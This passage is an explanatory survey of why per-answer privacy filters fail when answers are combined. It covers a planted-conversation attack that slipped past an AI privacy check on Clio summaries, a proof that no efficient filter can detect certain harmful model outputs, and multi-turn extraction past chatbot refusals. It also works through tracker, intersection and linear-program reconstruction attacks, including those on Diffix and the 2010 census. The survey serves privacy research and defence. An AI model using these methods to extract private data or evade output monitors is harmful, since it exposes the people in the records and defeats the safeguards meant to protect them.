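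The researchers then tested the privacy check on 163 summaries from which an attacker who knew five symptoms had learned the disease. The check flagged none of them and gave 57.7% of them the top rating. Using a stronger model for the check made no difference. The model's stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and gender were common information, and that the symptoms and conditions were generic.

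That reasoning is sensible if a summary describes many people. But someone who knows a man of that age with those symptoms could recognise him from the summary. The model had all the details, but it lacked that person's knowledge and had no information that the group contained only one real patient.

Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, considers the attack impractical. In its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company points out that an outsider would not know when a study was collecting conversations, and that planted ones would have to be selected by random sampling and pass human review. Staff checked every summary by hand before sharing it with outside researchers. A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed.

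Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test planted conversations, and that outside researchers who know a study's design would be better placed to plant them. But their own results partly support Anthropic. On Claude models, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000, and each of Anthropic's recent studies used about 250,000, so the attack would probably rarely succeed on the real system. The check's weakness is a separate problem that could affect any summary that describes one person without naming them.

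### Limiting what the summariser receives

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that produces similar summaries without relying on a model to recognise private details. The system adds random noise when grouping conversations and skips groups whose size, with noise added, is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. The model that writes the summary receives only those keywords, so it can't repeat other details from the conversations.

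This design provides differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summaries. A smaller value of the privacy parameter, epsilon, gives stronger protection. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a deliberately vulnerable version in which the keyword list consisted of the possible diseases. With epsilon at 25, 15 to 51% of the diseases the attacker extracted were correct, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. With epsilon at 50, the range was 58 to 100%.

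Both values are very weak compared with those used in real deployments. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations, with a total epsilon of at most 0.04 for all the aggregate statistics.

Urania's stronger privacy guarantee means that its summaries cover fewer topics than those of a system without the guarantee. It also protects each conversation separately, so someone with many conversations gets less protection. The method works only for a large group whose general pattern is worth reporting. It wouldn't help a chatbot answer a question about one employee's department, because the answer depends entirely on that employee's record.

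### Harm that no efficient filter can detect

Better models would presumably make better filters, but there is a theoretical limit to what any filter can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are harmful outputs that no efficient filter, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow too fast, can tell apart from harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which are locked messages that are quick to make but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open, even with many computers in parallel.

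In a well-known version, opening the puzzle requires calculating r^(2^t) mod n, which means squaring a number t times in a row and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to take a shortcut. Nobody knows a comparably fast method without them.

A language model chooses its words partly at random. In their proof, Ball and colleagues replace this randomness with a puzzle that looks random to anyone who can't open it. They define the resulting text as harmful or harmless according to the message locked in the puzzle. An efficient filter can't distinguish this text from the original model's harmless text, even if the filter runs for longer than the model that wrote it.

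The theorem shows that such a model and harm are possible, but not that they are common. The construction is artificial, since an ordinary reader couldn't open the puzzle either. The proof instead leaves the judgement of harm to an "oracle", which stands for what eventually happens in the world. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their related proofs about filtering prompts are contrived, but note that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Their more familiar example of harm that is hard to judge from the text is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients.

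In the theorem, the text contains the harm, but the filter doesn't have enough computing time to find it, and access to other answers wouldn't help it open a time-lock puzzle. Combined disclosure is a different problem because no single answer contains the harm. When the chatbot says which department the employee works in, even a filter with unlimited computing power would find only a harmless fact. It would need access to the other answers to help protect the employee.

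### What per-response filters do catch

Per-response filters work well against explicit disclosures. In Jathanna's test, a program replaced names and numbers with realistic false ones before sending each message, then restored the originals in the chatbot's reply. None of the personal data that Jathanna had marked in the 1,124 messages reached the chatbot. Jathanna then asked a language model to recover 196 of the original values from the altered messages, and it recovered none. It recovered three from messages altered by Presidio, which replaces each item with a label such as "person" and so shows where something is missing. A filter on a chatbot's answers could remove names and numbers in the same way, without a record of earlier answers.

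A per-response filter can also catch a combined conclusion if the model states it, as the assistant does in Qiao and colleagues' expense-report example. The filter only has to recognise one sensitive claim about one person. The failed check on Clio's summaries suggests that this is much harder when the text doesn't make clear whom it describes. In the expense-report example, a filter can identify the person by reading the manager's prompt as well as the answer.

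## Why rules applied to single answers fail when answers are combined

Because a per-response filter has no memory, its operator has in effect fixed a set of allowed question-and-answer pairs in advance. A user who can keep asking can collect all of them, so the filter protects a secret only if the pairs together don't reveal it.

In the employee example, the operator could remove the family detail from the allowed set, which would leave about three other people who fit. But another unusual fact about the employee could take its place. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes how a chatbot may refuse a direct request for a protected attribute but still reveal enough related attributes over many turns for the user to infer it.

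Even a filter that measured exactly how much each answer reveals could release a whole secret in pieces that each reveal nothing. Shamir (1979) described a way to split a secret into pieces so that a set number of them reveal it, while one fewer leaves it "completely undetermined". A simple version splits a secret digit in two. If the secret is 7, a randomly chosen digit, say 4, is added to it to get 11. The pieces are 4 and the last digit of the sum, 1. Either piece alone fits all ten possible secrets equally well, but anyone with both can work out that the secret is 7.

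### Totals over too few people

The oldest rule in statistical disclosure control is to withhold figures about very small groups. The US Census Bureau's *Census Protections Evolve Continuously to Address Emerging Threats* (2020) says that the bureau stopped publishing small-area data in 1930 because it could not disguise identities at that level. According to PRB (2023), a population research organisation, the bureau withheld certain tables from the 1970 and 1980 censuses based on the number of people or households in an area. Clio applies the same rule by discarding small groups of conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues also require each group to include a minimum number of separate accounts.

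A database that answers questions can apply the rule automatically. If it holds n records, it refuses any question about fewer than k people or more than n − k people. Without the upper limit, a user could ask for the total for everyone and the total for everyone except one person, then subtract to get that person's value.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, show how to get around both limits. Their example is an imaginary college with 12 employees and k = 2, so the database answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. One employee, Dodd, is the only woman who is a professor of computer science. The database refuses to give the total salary of female computer science professors, since that would be Dodd's own salary. But it does give these two totals:

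- The five women earn $90,000 between them.
- The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000.

The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Both totals would still be allowed if k were 4. A higher minimum doesn't prevent this attack, known as *differencing*, because two large groups can also differ by one person.

### The general tracker

Differencing requires the user to find a suitable pair of groups for each target. Denning and colleagues found a more general method that needs only one helper group for the whole database. They call this group a *general tracker*.

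Let C be the group the user wants to know about, which is too small for the database to answer, and let T be the tracker. Write q for the total over a group. Then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The formula works because everyone is either in T or outside it. The total for "C or T" covers everyone in T, plus any members of C outside it. The total for "C or not T" covers everyone outside T, plus any members of C inside it. Adding the two totals counts everyone in the database once and the members of C one extra time, so subtracting the total for the whole database leaves the total for C.

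The database will answer all four questions if T contains at least 2k and at most n − 2k people. C has fewer than k members, so "C or T" contains at least 2k people and fewer than (n − 2k) + k = n − k, which is within the permitted range. The same is true of "C or not T", because the number of people outside T is also between 2k and n − 2k.

In the college, these limits are 4 and 8, so the seven men can serve as the tracker.

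| Question | People covered | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, or female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, or female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

Dodd's salary is 119,000 + 90,000 − 104,000 − 90,000 = $15,000. The two figures for women cancel because Dodd is already counted among the women. With the full formula, the same tracker works for any other small group in the college, whether its members are men, women or both.

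A user can usually find a tracker by guessing. Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Jan Schlörer, who had discovered an earlier kind of tracker. He found that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups will work. Raising k, the minimum group size, doesn't help much. A general tracker can exist as long as k is no more than a quarter of n, the number of records, and a pair of trackers used together can work up to a third. At that limit, the database refuses questions about any group smaller than a third of its records, which makes it nearly useless for statistics.

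The attack works only if the attacker can get exact answers and choose the groups. A chatbot connected to a payroll database could allow both in ordinary conversation. A filter that checked the size of the group behind each answer would allow every total in the table.

### Limiting the overlap between questions

Differencing works because the two groups have almost all their members in common, so an obvious remedy is to limit how much they can overlap. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. In their model, each question asks for the total over exactly k people, and no two questions may share more than r people. If the user already knows m of the values, learning another one takes at least

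1 + (k − m − 1) / r

questions. To isolate one person's value, the user has to cancel out everyone else whose value is unknown, so each of those people must appear in at least two questions. The first question covers k people. At most m of them are already known and one may be the target, which leaves at least k − m − 1 to cancel. Each later question can include at most r of them.

Suppose each question covers 20 people, any two questions can share only one person, and the user knows nothing in advance. The formula gives a minimum of 20 questions. Dobkin and colleagues also found a method that succeeds with 39 in a database of at least 381 people. With fewer than 210 people, no series of permitted questions can reveal anyone's exact value, because there are too few people to form the necessary groups. If questions may instead share 19 of their 20 people, a user who already knows one person's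 salary needs only two questions to learn another's, replacing the known person with the target in the second question.

It is hard to judge by eye which totals are safe to release together. In another of the paper's examples, nine political donors are grouped by industry, party, region and how much the administration favours them. The database gives only 12 totals, each covering three donors. No total reveals an individual donation on its own, but the 12 together form a set of equations with only one solution, so anyone who solves them learns what all nine people gave. A user can also learn someone's exact value from medians alone. If the database gives only the median of k values, where k is odd and all values differ, this takes at most 3(k + 1)/2 + 2 questions, or 20 when k is 11.

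An overlap limit is a stateful monitor, because the database has to keep a history of questions and compare each new one with it. InformIT's *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* lists three drawbacks. The database has to keep an up-to-date record for every user, and several users can evade the limit by pooling their answers. The database also can no longer give figures for both a group and part of it, though hospitals routinely need figures for both all patients and those receiving a particular treatment.

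### Tables that are anonymous only on their own

Instead of answering questions one by one, an organisation can publish a single table with the identifying details blurred. The best-known rule for such tables comes from Sweeney's *k-Anonymity* (2002). A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. With k = 5, anyone who looks up a person in the table by age, sex and postcode will find at least five matching rows. Publishers usually achieve this by replacing exact values with broader ones, such as a birth year instead of a birth date.

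Sweeney had shown why such a rule was needed by finding the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. Six people on the Cambridge voter list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those, only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

The rule applies to one table at a time, and Sweeney's own paper describes how two tables can defeat it. Suppose a hospital publishes two versions of the same records, each 2-anonymous. One gives exact birth years but cuts the last digit from some postcodes, while the other gives full postcodes but only the decade of birth for some patients. Both list each patient's medical problem, and each has only one white patient who was short of breath. A reader can therefore match the two rows and learn that this patient was a man born in 1964 who lived in postcode 02138, a description that fits nobody else in the records. A chatbot could reveal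 the same details by giving the birth year in one answer and the full postcode in another.

Sweeney's remedy is to build each new release on the previous one, or to treat everything already published as data a reader could use for matching. This works when one organisation publishes both tables and can take its earlier releases into account. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith studied what happens when two organisations publish independently in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008).

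Ganta and colleagues give an example in which two hospitals in the same city release tables of discharged patients. One table is 4-anonymous and the other is 6-anonymous. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. Four rows in one table could be hers, and they list AIDS, heart disease and viral infection. Six rows in the other could be hers, and they list AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both, so the employer learns her diagnosis. They call this an *intersection attack*.

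Researchers tested the attack on two sets of census records, with occupation as the secret. From each set they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, then made each sample 5-anonymous separately. Comparing the two samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one set and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the possibilities to four occupations or fewer for more than 60% of the shared people in the first set and about 95% in the second. One likely reason for the gap is that the first set has only 14 occupations and the second has 247, so two groups containing the same person are less likely to have other occupations in common in the second set.

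These results assume that the attacker knows the person is in both samples and can tell which group of rows could be that person's. Larger values of k made the attack less successful. Two stricter versions of the rule did better than k-anonymity but still left many people exposed. *ℓ-diversity* requires a variety of secret values within each group, and *t-closeness* requires each group's values to resemble those of the whole table. Both made the data much coarser. In the second set of records, the average group grew from 45 people under k-anonymity to about 450 under one ℓ-diversity setting and nearly 1,300 under one t-closeness setting.

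Ganta and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in k-anonymity, which wasn't designed for independent releases. But it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on k-anonymity. Neither hospital could have protected Alice by keeping a complete record of its own releases, because the disclosure also depended on what the other hospital released. Two companies whose chatbots answer questions about the same customers would have the same problem.

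### When checking each answer alone is enough

A rule for single answers can give complete protection. Miklau and Suciu (2006), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, call a record *critical* to an answer if deleting it would change that answer in at least one possible version of the database. Assuming that records are present independently of one another, they prove that an answer reveals nothing about a secret, however likely each record is to be in the database, exactly when no record is critical to both. If every answer passes this test separately, no record critical to any of the answers is critical to the secret, so all the answers together reveal nothing about it.

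Shamir's pieces fail Miklau and Suciu's test because of the words "however likely". The last digit of the sum reveals nothing about the secret only if every random digit is equally likely. If the random digit were usually 4, the last digit of the sum would be a good clue to the secret.

The test is too strict for most purposes. It allows a list of managers' names when the secret is who works in human resources, but it rules out any total that includes Dodd's salary. Even a list of all employees' names fails when the secret is their phone numbers, because the list reveals something about how many records there are. In the employee example, each answer depends on the employee's own record, so the chatbot would have to refuse all four. Real records are also rarely independent, since relatives share addresses and colleagues share offices.

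A looser rule would let each answer reveal a little. Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit on how much a language model's answers can reveal in total under such a rule. If a single answer reveals at most b about a forbidden conclusion on average, then t answers to questions chosen in advance reveal at most t × b, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. A cap on each answer therefore limits the total only if the number of answers is also limited and the extra term is small. With Shamir's pieces, b is zero and the extra term accounts for the entire secret.

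### Four ways out

Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep individual records completely secret while giving exact statistics about any group a user chooses. An operator has to compromise on either secrecy or the statistics, and there are four main ways to do so.

One solution is to allow fewer answers, so that even all the allowed answers combined are safe. The operator can divide the records into fixed blocks and answer questions only about whole blocks. However users add and subtract the totals, they can't learn anything more detailed than the total for one block. A filter can enforce this without storing past questions, but users can't choose their own groups. The records also can't change freely, because if one person joins a block, the difference between the totals before and after reveals that person's value. InformIT's version therefore adds and removes records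 in pairs.

Sweeney proposed a similar approach for tables: anonymise the data first, then answer every question from the anonymised version. The firm could remove family details from the staff records and merge starting years into broad bands before giving the records to its chatbot. No series of questions could then extract the missing details from the chatbot. This is probably the most practical option for an operator who has only a per-response filter, although Alice's case shows that someone else's data can still reveal those details.

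Another way is to add randomness. For example, the database can calculate each total from a random sample of the group, so that subtracting one total from another no longer isolates one person's value. If there is too little noise, enough answers can still reveal almost the whole database. Ganta and colleagues show that differential privacy, which sets the noise by a strict rule, still gives a meaningful guarantee when an attacker combines the results with outside information, including releases the publisher doesn't know about. It is the only one of the four methods that would have helped the two hospitals without requiring them to coordinate.

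The operator can also keep a history of its answers and refuse to give a new one that would reveal too much when combined with them. An overlap limit is a simple version of this. *PlanTwin* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by adding up what they have disclosed about each object across turns. Most users still get exact answers, but the method depends on linkage, the ability to tell which requests come from the same person or group.

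Finally, the operator can cap the number of answers. A cap alone does little when answers are exact, since two totals were enough to reveal Dodd's salary. It works better alongside an overlap limit. With groups of 20 and at most one shared person, a user with no prior knowledge who stops at 19 questions can't work out anyone's exact value. But a user with two accounts can ask 38 questions, and if the database doesn't link the accounts, the overlap limit doesn't apply across them. In that case, a user who already knew one person's value would need only two questions, one from each account.

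## How many approximate answers reveal a whole database

A tracker needs exact totals, so an obvious defence is to make every answer slightly wrong. *Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows how wrong the answers have to be to protect the data.

Their model gives each of n people one secret bit, which is 1 if the person has some sensitive trait, such as an illness, and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows who the n people are and can ask how many people in any group of them have a 1. The database returns a count that is off by at most E. The attacker wins by recovering almost all of the bits, an outcome known as *blatant non-privacy*. Real records hold more than one bit, but an attacker who already knows enough to recognise each record may want only one more fact about each person.

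### Asking about every group

Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for a list of bits that matches every answer to within E. The true list matches, and others may too, but any matching list is provably wrong about at most 4E people.

The proof looks at the two kinds of mistake separately:

- Suppose the list gives a 1 to a people whose true bit is 0. The true count for that group is 0, so the database's answer was at most E. The list implies a count of a, which must be within E of that answer, so a is at most 2E.
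- Suppose the list gives a 0 to b people whose true bit is 1. The true count for that group is b, so the answer was at least b − E. The list implies a count of 0, which must also be within E of the answer, so b is at most 2E.

The attacker doesn't know who is in these two groups, but has asked about every group and so has asked about these.

With 12 people and an error of at most 1, the attacker can reject any list that wrongly says three healthy people are ill. Such a list implies a count of 3 for those three, which would require an answer of at least 2, but the database's answer was at most 1. A list that survives therefore marks at most two healthy people as ill and at most two ill people as healthy. With 1,000 people and an error of at most 10, the attacker gets at least 960 bits right. The attacker always gets more than half the bits right if the maximum error is less than an eighth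 of the number of people.

The attack is impractical because n people form 2ⁿ groups. Twelve people form 4,096 groups, but for 1,000 people the number of groups has 302 digits.

### Random groups and a linear program

Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a computer can carry out. The attacker asks about roughly n(log n)² randomly chosen groups. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover all but a vanishing share of the bits.

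The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a list is wrong about d people. A random group includes about half of them, and each one makes the list's count too high or too low by one. Some of these errors cancel, but the remaining gap is typically at least about √d/2. If a list is wrong about 1,000 people out of 10,000, its count for a random group is typically off by 16 or more, so answers accurate to within two or three people would quickly rule it out. To hide such gaps, the errors in the database's answers have to grow in line with √n.

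There are too many lists to check one by one, so the attacker treats each bit as an unknown number between 0 and 1. Each answer gives a constraint: the unknowns for the people in the group must add up to within E of the answer. Finding numbers that satisfy these constraints is a *linear program*, a standard problem that ordinary software solves quickly. The attacker then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

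Errors of around √n can make small counts useless. In a database of 10,000 people, an error of 100 hardly matters to a count of 5,000 but is twice as large as a count of 50. The alternative is to answer fewer questions. Dwork and Nissim point out in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that a database needs less noise if the number of questions is small compared with the number of people, and that this condition becomes more realistic as databases grow.

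### When some answers are completely wrong

*The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that an operator can't defeat the attack by giving a few wildly false answers. The paper's linear program sets no fixed limit on the errors. It finds the numbers that minimize the total disagreement with all the answers.

In a database of four people, for example, Ann and Bob have a 1, while Cal and Dee have a 0. The attacker asks about every pair, and one of the six answers is wrong.

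| Pair | Database's answer | True count |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 2 | 2 |
| Ann and Cal | 2 | 1 |
| Ann and Dee | 1 | 1 |
| Bob and Cal | 1 | 1 |
| Bob and Dee | 1 | 1 |
| Cal and Dee | 0 | 0 |

No list of bits fits all six answers. The true list disagrees with them by 1 in total, and each of the other 15 lists disagrees by at least 2. Allowing fractions doesn't improve the fit, so the linear program returns the true bits and reveals which answer was false.

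Dwork and colleagues proved that the method works for large databases even if up to about 23.9% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong, provided the rest have errors well below √n. Their result applies to questions that give each person a random weight, and the number of questions only has to be a fixed multiple of n. Above 23.9%, someone who knows the questions and chooses the false answers carefully can make the program return any database they like. An attacker with unlimited computing time needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate.

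If the database adds independent random noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative, almost every answer needs noise of around √n, so falsifying only an occasional suspicious answer would achieve little. Publishing one noisy table instead of answering questions doesn't avoid the problem either, because the attacker can work out the answers from it.

### Why fresh noise averages out

Noise protects the data even less if the database draws it afresh each time someone repeats a question. The average of t answers has an error of about σ/√t, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one answer. If σ is 10, the average of 400 answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, so rounding the average usually gives the exact count.

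The same thing can happen to text that people send to a chatbot. Small firms ask chatbots about confidential prices and costs, and some privacy tools disguise the numbers before a prompt leaves the firm. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a chatbot's provider could recover from a series of disguised prompts about the same products. Real unit costs are rarely public, so the researchers invented firms, with typical profit margins based on public figures. The provider in their test knew how each disguise worked and what prices and margins were usual in the firm's sector, and could tell which prompts came from the same firm.

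One disguise multiplies each number by a random factor between 0.1 and 10. Suppose a price of 100 appears as 900 in one prompt and as 12 in another. Since the factor is at most 10 and at least 0.1, the true price must be at least 90 (900 divided by 10) and at most 120 (12 divided by 0.1). The highest possible price is 100 times the lowest after one prompt, but typically only about 1.7 times the lowest after 16.

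The table shows how often the provider's estimate was close, meaning within 5 percentage points for a profit margin or 10% for a unit cost. Guesses based only on the sector's figures were close for 20.0% of margins and 15.0% of unit costs.

| Disguise, drawn afresh for each prompt | Secret | After 1 prompt | After 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random factor for each number | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% |
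| Random substitutes that keep the numbers in order | Margin | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Random noise, at its weakest setting | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% |

In a test of single prompts, all three disguises would have seemed to protect these secrets fairly well. The gains mostly remained when the true prices and costs drifted by up to 5% between prompts.

Reusing one disguise for all of a firm's prompts protected the data much better than using a new one for each prompt. With an attack designed for both cases, the provider's success against the order-preserving disguise rose from 23.9% to 53.9% when each prompt had a new disguise, but only to 24.4% when the firm reused one. A reused disguise gives the provider the same view each time, but that view can still reveal something. For example, if a firm multiplies its prices and costs by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change, so even one prompt reveals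 the margin.

These disguises protect what a firm sends to a chatbot, and a per-response filter deals with what the chatbot sends back, but a filter that added new noise to a salary every time someone asked would have the same weakness. It could avoid this without storing past answers by calculating the noise from the question and the data, so that the same question always got the same answer.

### The attack on Diffix

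Diffix, a commercial system made by Aircloak, calculated its noise in this way. It let analysts ask unlimited counting questions about a sensitive database. It added more noise for each extra condition in a question, hid small counts, and restricted the query language so analysts couldn't easily ask the same question in many forms. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

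In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2018) describe an attack on a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to learn which loans had a particular status. Describing a random group would normally take many conditions, which would add a lot of noise to the answer. They avoided this by using arithmetic on the identification numbers to select irregular groups with only a few conditions.

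Diffix answered 3,500 questions about 73 clients, adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each count. The linear program recovered the status of all 73 loans. It also recovered every loan's status in three other sets, of 110, 130 and 142 clients. The noise was well below √n, which ranges from 8.5 to 11.9 for these four sets.

In simulations with 100 people and the same noise, Cohen and Nissim needed about 1,150 questions to get 95% of the bits right and about 2,050 to get 99%. Every linear program took less than four seconds on a laptop. They also simulated an attacker who didn't know the identification numbers. Among 100 possible numbers, the attacker found 11 of the 12 in use, with no false positives.

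No question was repeated, so giving repeated questions the same noise didn't help. Hiding small counts didn't help either, because the groups were large enough for their counts to be shown. Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness. *Diffix Elm* (2022) describes a later version that doesn't let analysts specify which people a count includes. A similar attack on that version requires a column of partly random text, such as identification codes, whose values the attacker already knows. Restricting how users choose groups therefore gives real protection, but it rules out some legitimate questions.

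### How precision and the number of questions trade off

In *AuditLock*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how recovery improves with each additional question. They studied offices that let outsiders test synthetic data against protected records and report only averages. In their experiment, the averages were exact, each of 400 records had a hidden yes-or-no label, and the attacker knew which records were included.

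| Questions | Labels recovered, on average |
|---|---|
| 40 | 64% |
| 200 | 84% |
| 400 | 100% |

Guessing would get about half of the labels right, so 40 questions revealed only a little. These figures come from a simple method that ignores that each label has only two possible values. A linear program that kept each label within the permitted range recovered every label with about 0.6 questions per record, or 240 questions for 400 records.

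The researchers then made the answers less precise. Rounding each total to the nearest multiple of 0.3√n raised the number of questions needed to only about 0.7 per record. Rounding to multiples of √n, or adding noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.3√n, prevented full recovery in at least 19 of every 20 runs, in tests that stopped at 1.2 questions per record. Diffix's noise was larger than 0.3√n for the set of 73 clients, but Cohen and Nissim still recovered everything by asking 48 questions per client. An operator who relies on noise therefore also has to limit the number of answers.

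### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

Statistical offices mostly publish fixed tables instead of answering questions, but an attacker can treat each published figure as an answer. The 2010 US census produced more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Those 34 sets contained about five billion independent counts, or 16 per person. The Census Bureau had swapped some households' locations before making the tables but added no noise to the counts.

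One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Separate tables gave their sexes and ages, their races, and the sexes and ages of the White and Black residents. Only one list of 16 people fits all of these tables. Twelve of the people on it are Black, and one is a White man aged 67 to 69. One table counts him as White and not Hispanic, and another shows he was the only man of that age in the block. Anyone who knew that a man of that age lived there could combine the two tables and learn his race and ethnicity.

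Software solved the same kind of puzzle for the whole country. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list of residents fits the tables, apart from exact ages within some age bands. An attacker can confirm this from the published tables alone. Across the country, any two lists that fit the tables differ in at most 20.1% of their records. Leaving out two of the 34 sets of tables would have reduced the number of people in these single-list blocks by 14.3 million.

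The rebuilt records have no names, so an attacker has to match them to another file by address, sex and age. Census Bureau researchers had earlier estimated that such matching could correctly identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. According to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), this was a worst case in which the attacker had names and addresses as accurate as the bureau's own. About a quarter of the 238 million proposed matches were wrong.

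### The dispute over the census results

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance. They compared this to running a clinical trial without a control group. In their simulation, most of the matches the bureau had reported would also have occurred by chance. Ruggles later added that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the rebuilt records were wrong.

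*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* points out that anyone can guess that a person has the most common race and ethnicity in their block, and will often be right. Census tables are supposed to allow inferences of that kind, so a correct guess doesn't show that the Census Bureau failed to protect anyone's answers.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argues that practically infinitely many reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, notes that Dinur and Nissim's theory doesn't guarantee a single solution, since many databases may fit the same statistics.

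Abowd and colleagues answer the objection about multiple solutions well because they measured how much the solutions could differ. For 97 million people, the solutions don't differ at all in the features tested. An attacker also knows which blocks these people live in, so a private investigator could concentrate on those blocks.

They answered the objections about chance and majority guesses by looking at people whose race and ethnicity were not the most common in their block. A majority guess is always wrong for these people. In the blocks with only one possible list, the attack inferred the census responses of 3.4 million of them with 95% accuracy.

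The critics still have a good case against the figure of 58%, which includes many people whose answers an attacker could have guessed. The stronger result covers only about 1% of the population, and only their race and ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues suggest that similar attacks could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a child was adopted, but they didn't test this. The bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census in response to these attacks.

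### Small sets of statistics

An organisation that publishes far fewer statistics than the census may still expose some people. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) tested this in *DeSIA* on census-derived data, with one published count for every four people. The attacker knew the target's sex, age and race, knew that nobody else in the dataset shared all three, and wanted to learn whether the target was Hispanic. The researchers replaced the true values of that attribute with random ones, so the attacker couldn't guess the answer from the target's other details.

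The attacker first checks whether only one answer is possible. For example, they assume the target is not Hispanic and check whether any dataset could then produce the published counts. If none could, the target must be Hispanic. When both answers are possible, they use a model trained on thousands of simulated datasets to estimate which is more likely.

Given one Hispanic and one non-Hispanic target, the attack would correctly tell which was which 75% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and methods that try to rebuild the whole dataset reached at most 64%. When the attack was set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 non-Hispanic targets, it still identified 14% of the Hispanic ones, so most people were fairly safe but a minority were not. When the researchers left out the people for whom only one answer was possible, the success rate fell to 67%, still above chance, so the counts also gave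 clues about the others.

### What applies to a chatbot's answers

The theorems apply directly to a chatbot that gives counts, totals or averages from a fixed database, regardless of the wording around the numbers. Saying "about 40" instead of 43 adds an error of 3, which is small compared with √n unless the attacker is studying only a handful of people. The attacker can also target just part of the database, as Cohen and Nissim did with 73 of the 827 loans. At 0.6 exact answers per record, attacking a group of 400 employees would take 240 questions, which a simple program could send.

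Prose answers are harder to use this way because, to write a constraint, the attacker has to know which people an answer covers and what information it gives about each of them. A statement such as "several people in the finance team have complained" doesn't give a definite number or a clear time period. The documents behind a chatbot may also change between questions, so two true answers could contradict each other.

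Unlike random noise, a language model's mistakes may be the same every time, so averaging won't remove them. The linear program can cope with many false answers, but only if the others are close to the truth. Domingo-Ferrer observes that nobody has developed a theory like Dinur and Nissim's for reconstructing a model's training data, although researchers have proved some limits on the risk. Extracting the documents that a chatbot looks up is a different task, but the theorems don't cover it either unless the answers take a known numerical form.

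There is little evidence yet on how much the surrounding text would help a numerical attack. Li and colleagues had language models read the text around the disguised numbers, which raised the provider's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. Their prompts were invented and contained only weak clues, such as the firm's city, so real business correspondence might reveal more.

An operator therefore can't use the theorems to work out how many prose answers are safe. They give conditions under which an attack must succeed, but an attack may also succeed when those conditions aren't met. Four ordinary answers were enough to identify the employee who complained, because the attacker wanted only one name, not the whole staff database.

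## Refusing the answer that would complete a disclosure

An operator that stores past answers can check each new question against them and refuse any that would complete a disclosure. This is *query auditing*, the most exact form of stateful monitor. *A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two kinds. One examines a log afterwards to find out whether past answers could have revealed something confidential. The other, *online auditing*, decides whether to answer each question as it arrives, so it can prevent the disclosure. The census researchers were in effect auditing in the first way when they looked for blocks whose published tables fit only one list of residents.

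### Checking a new total against the old ones

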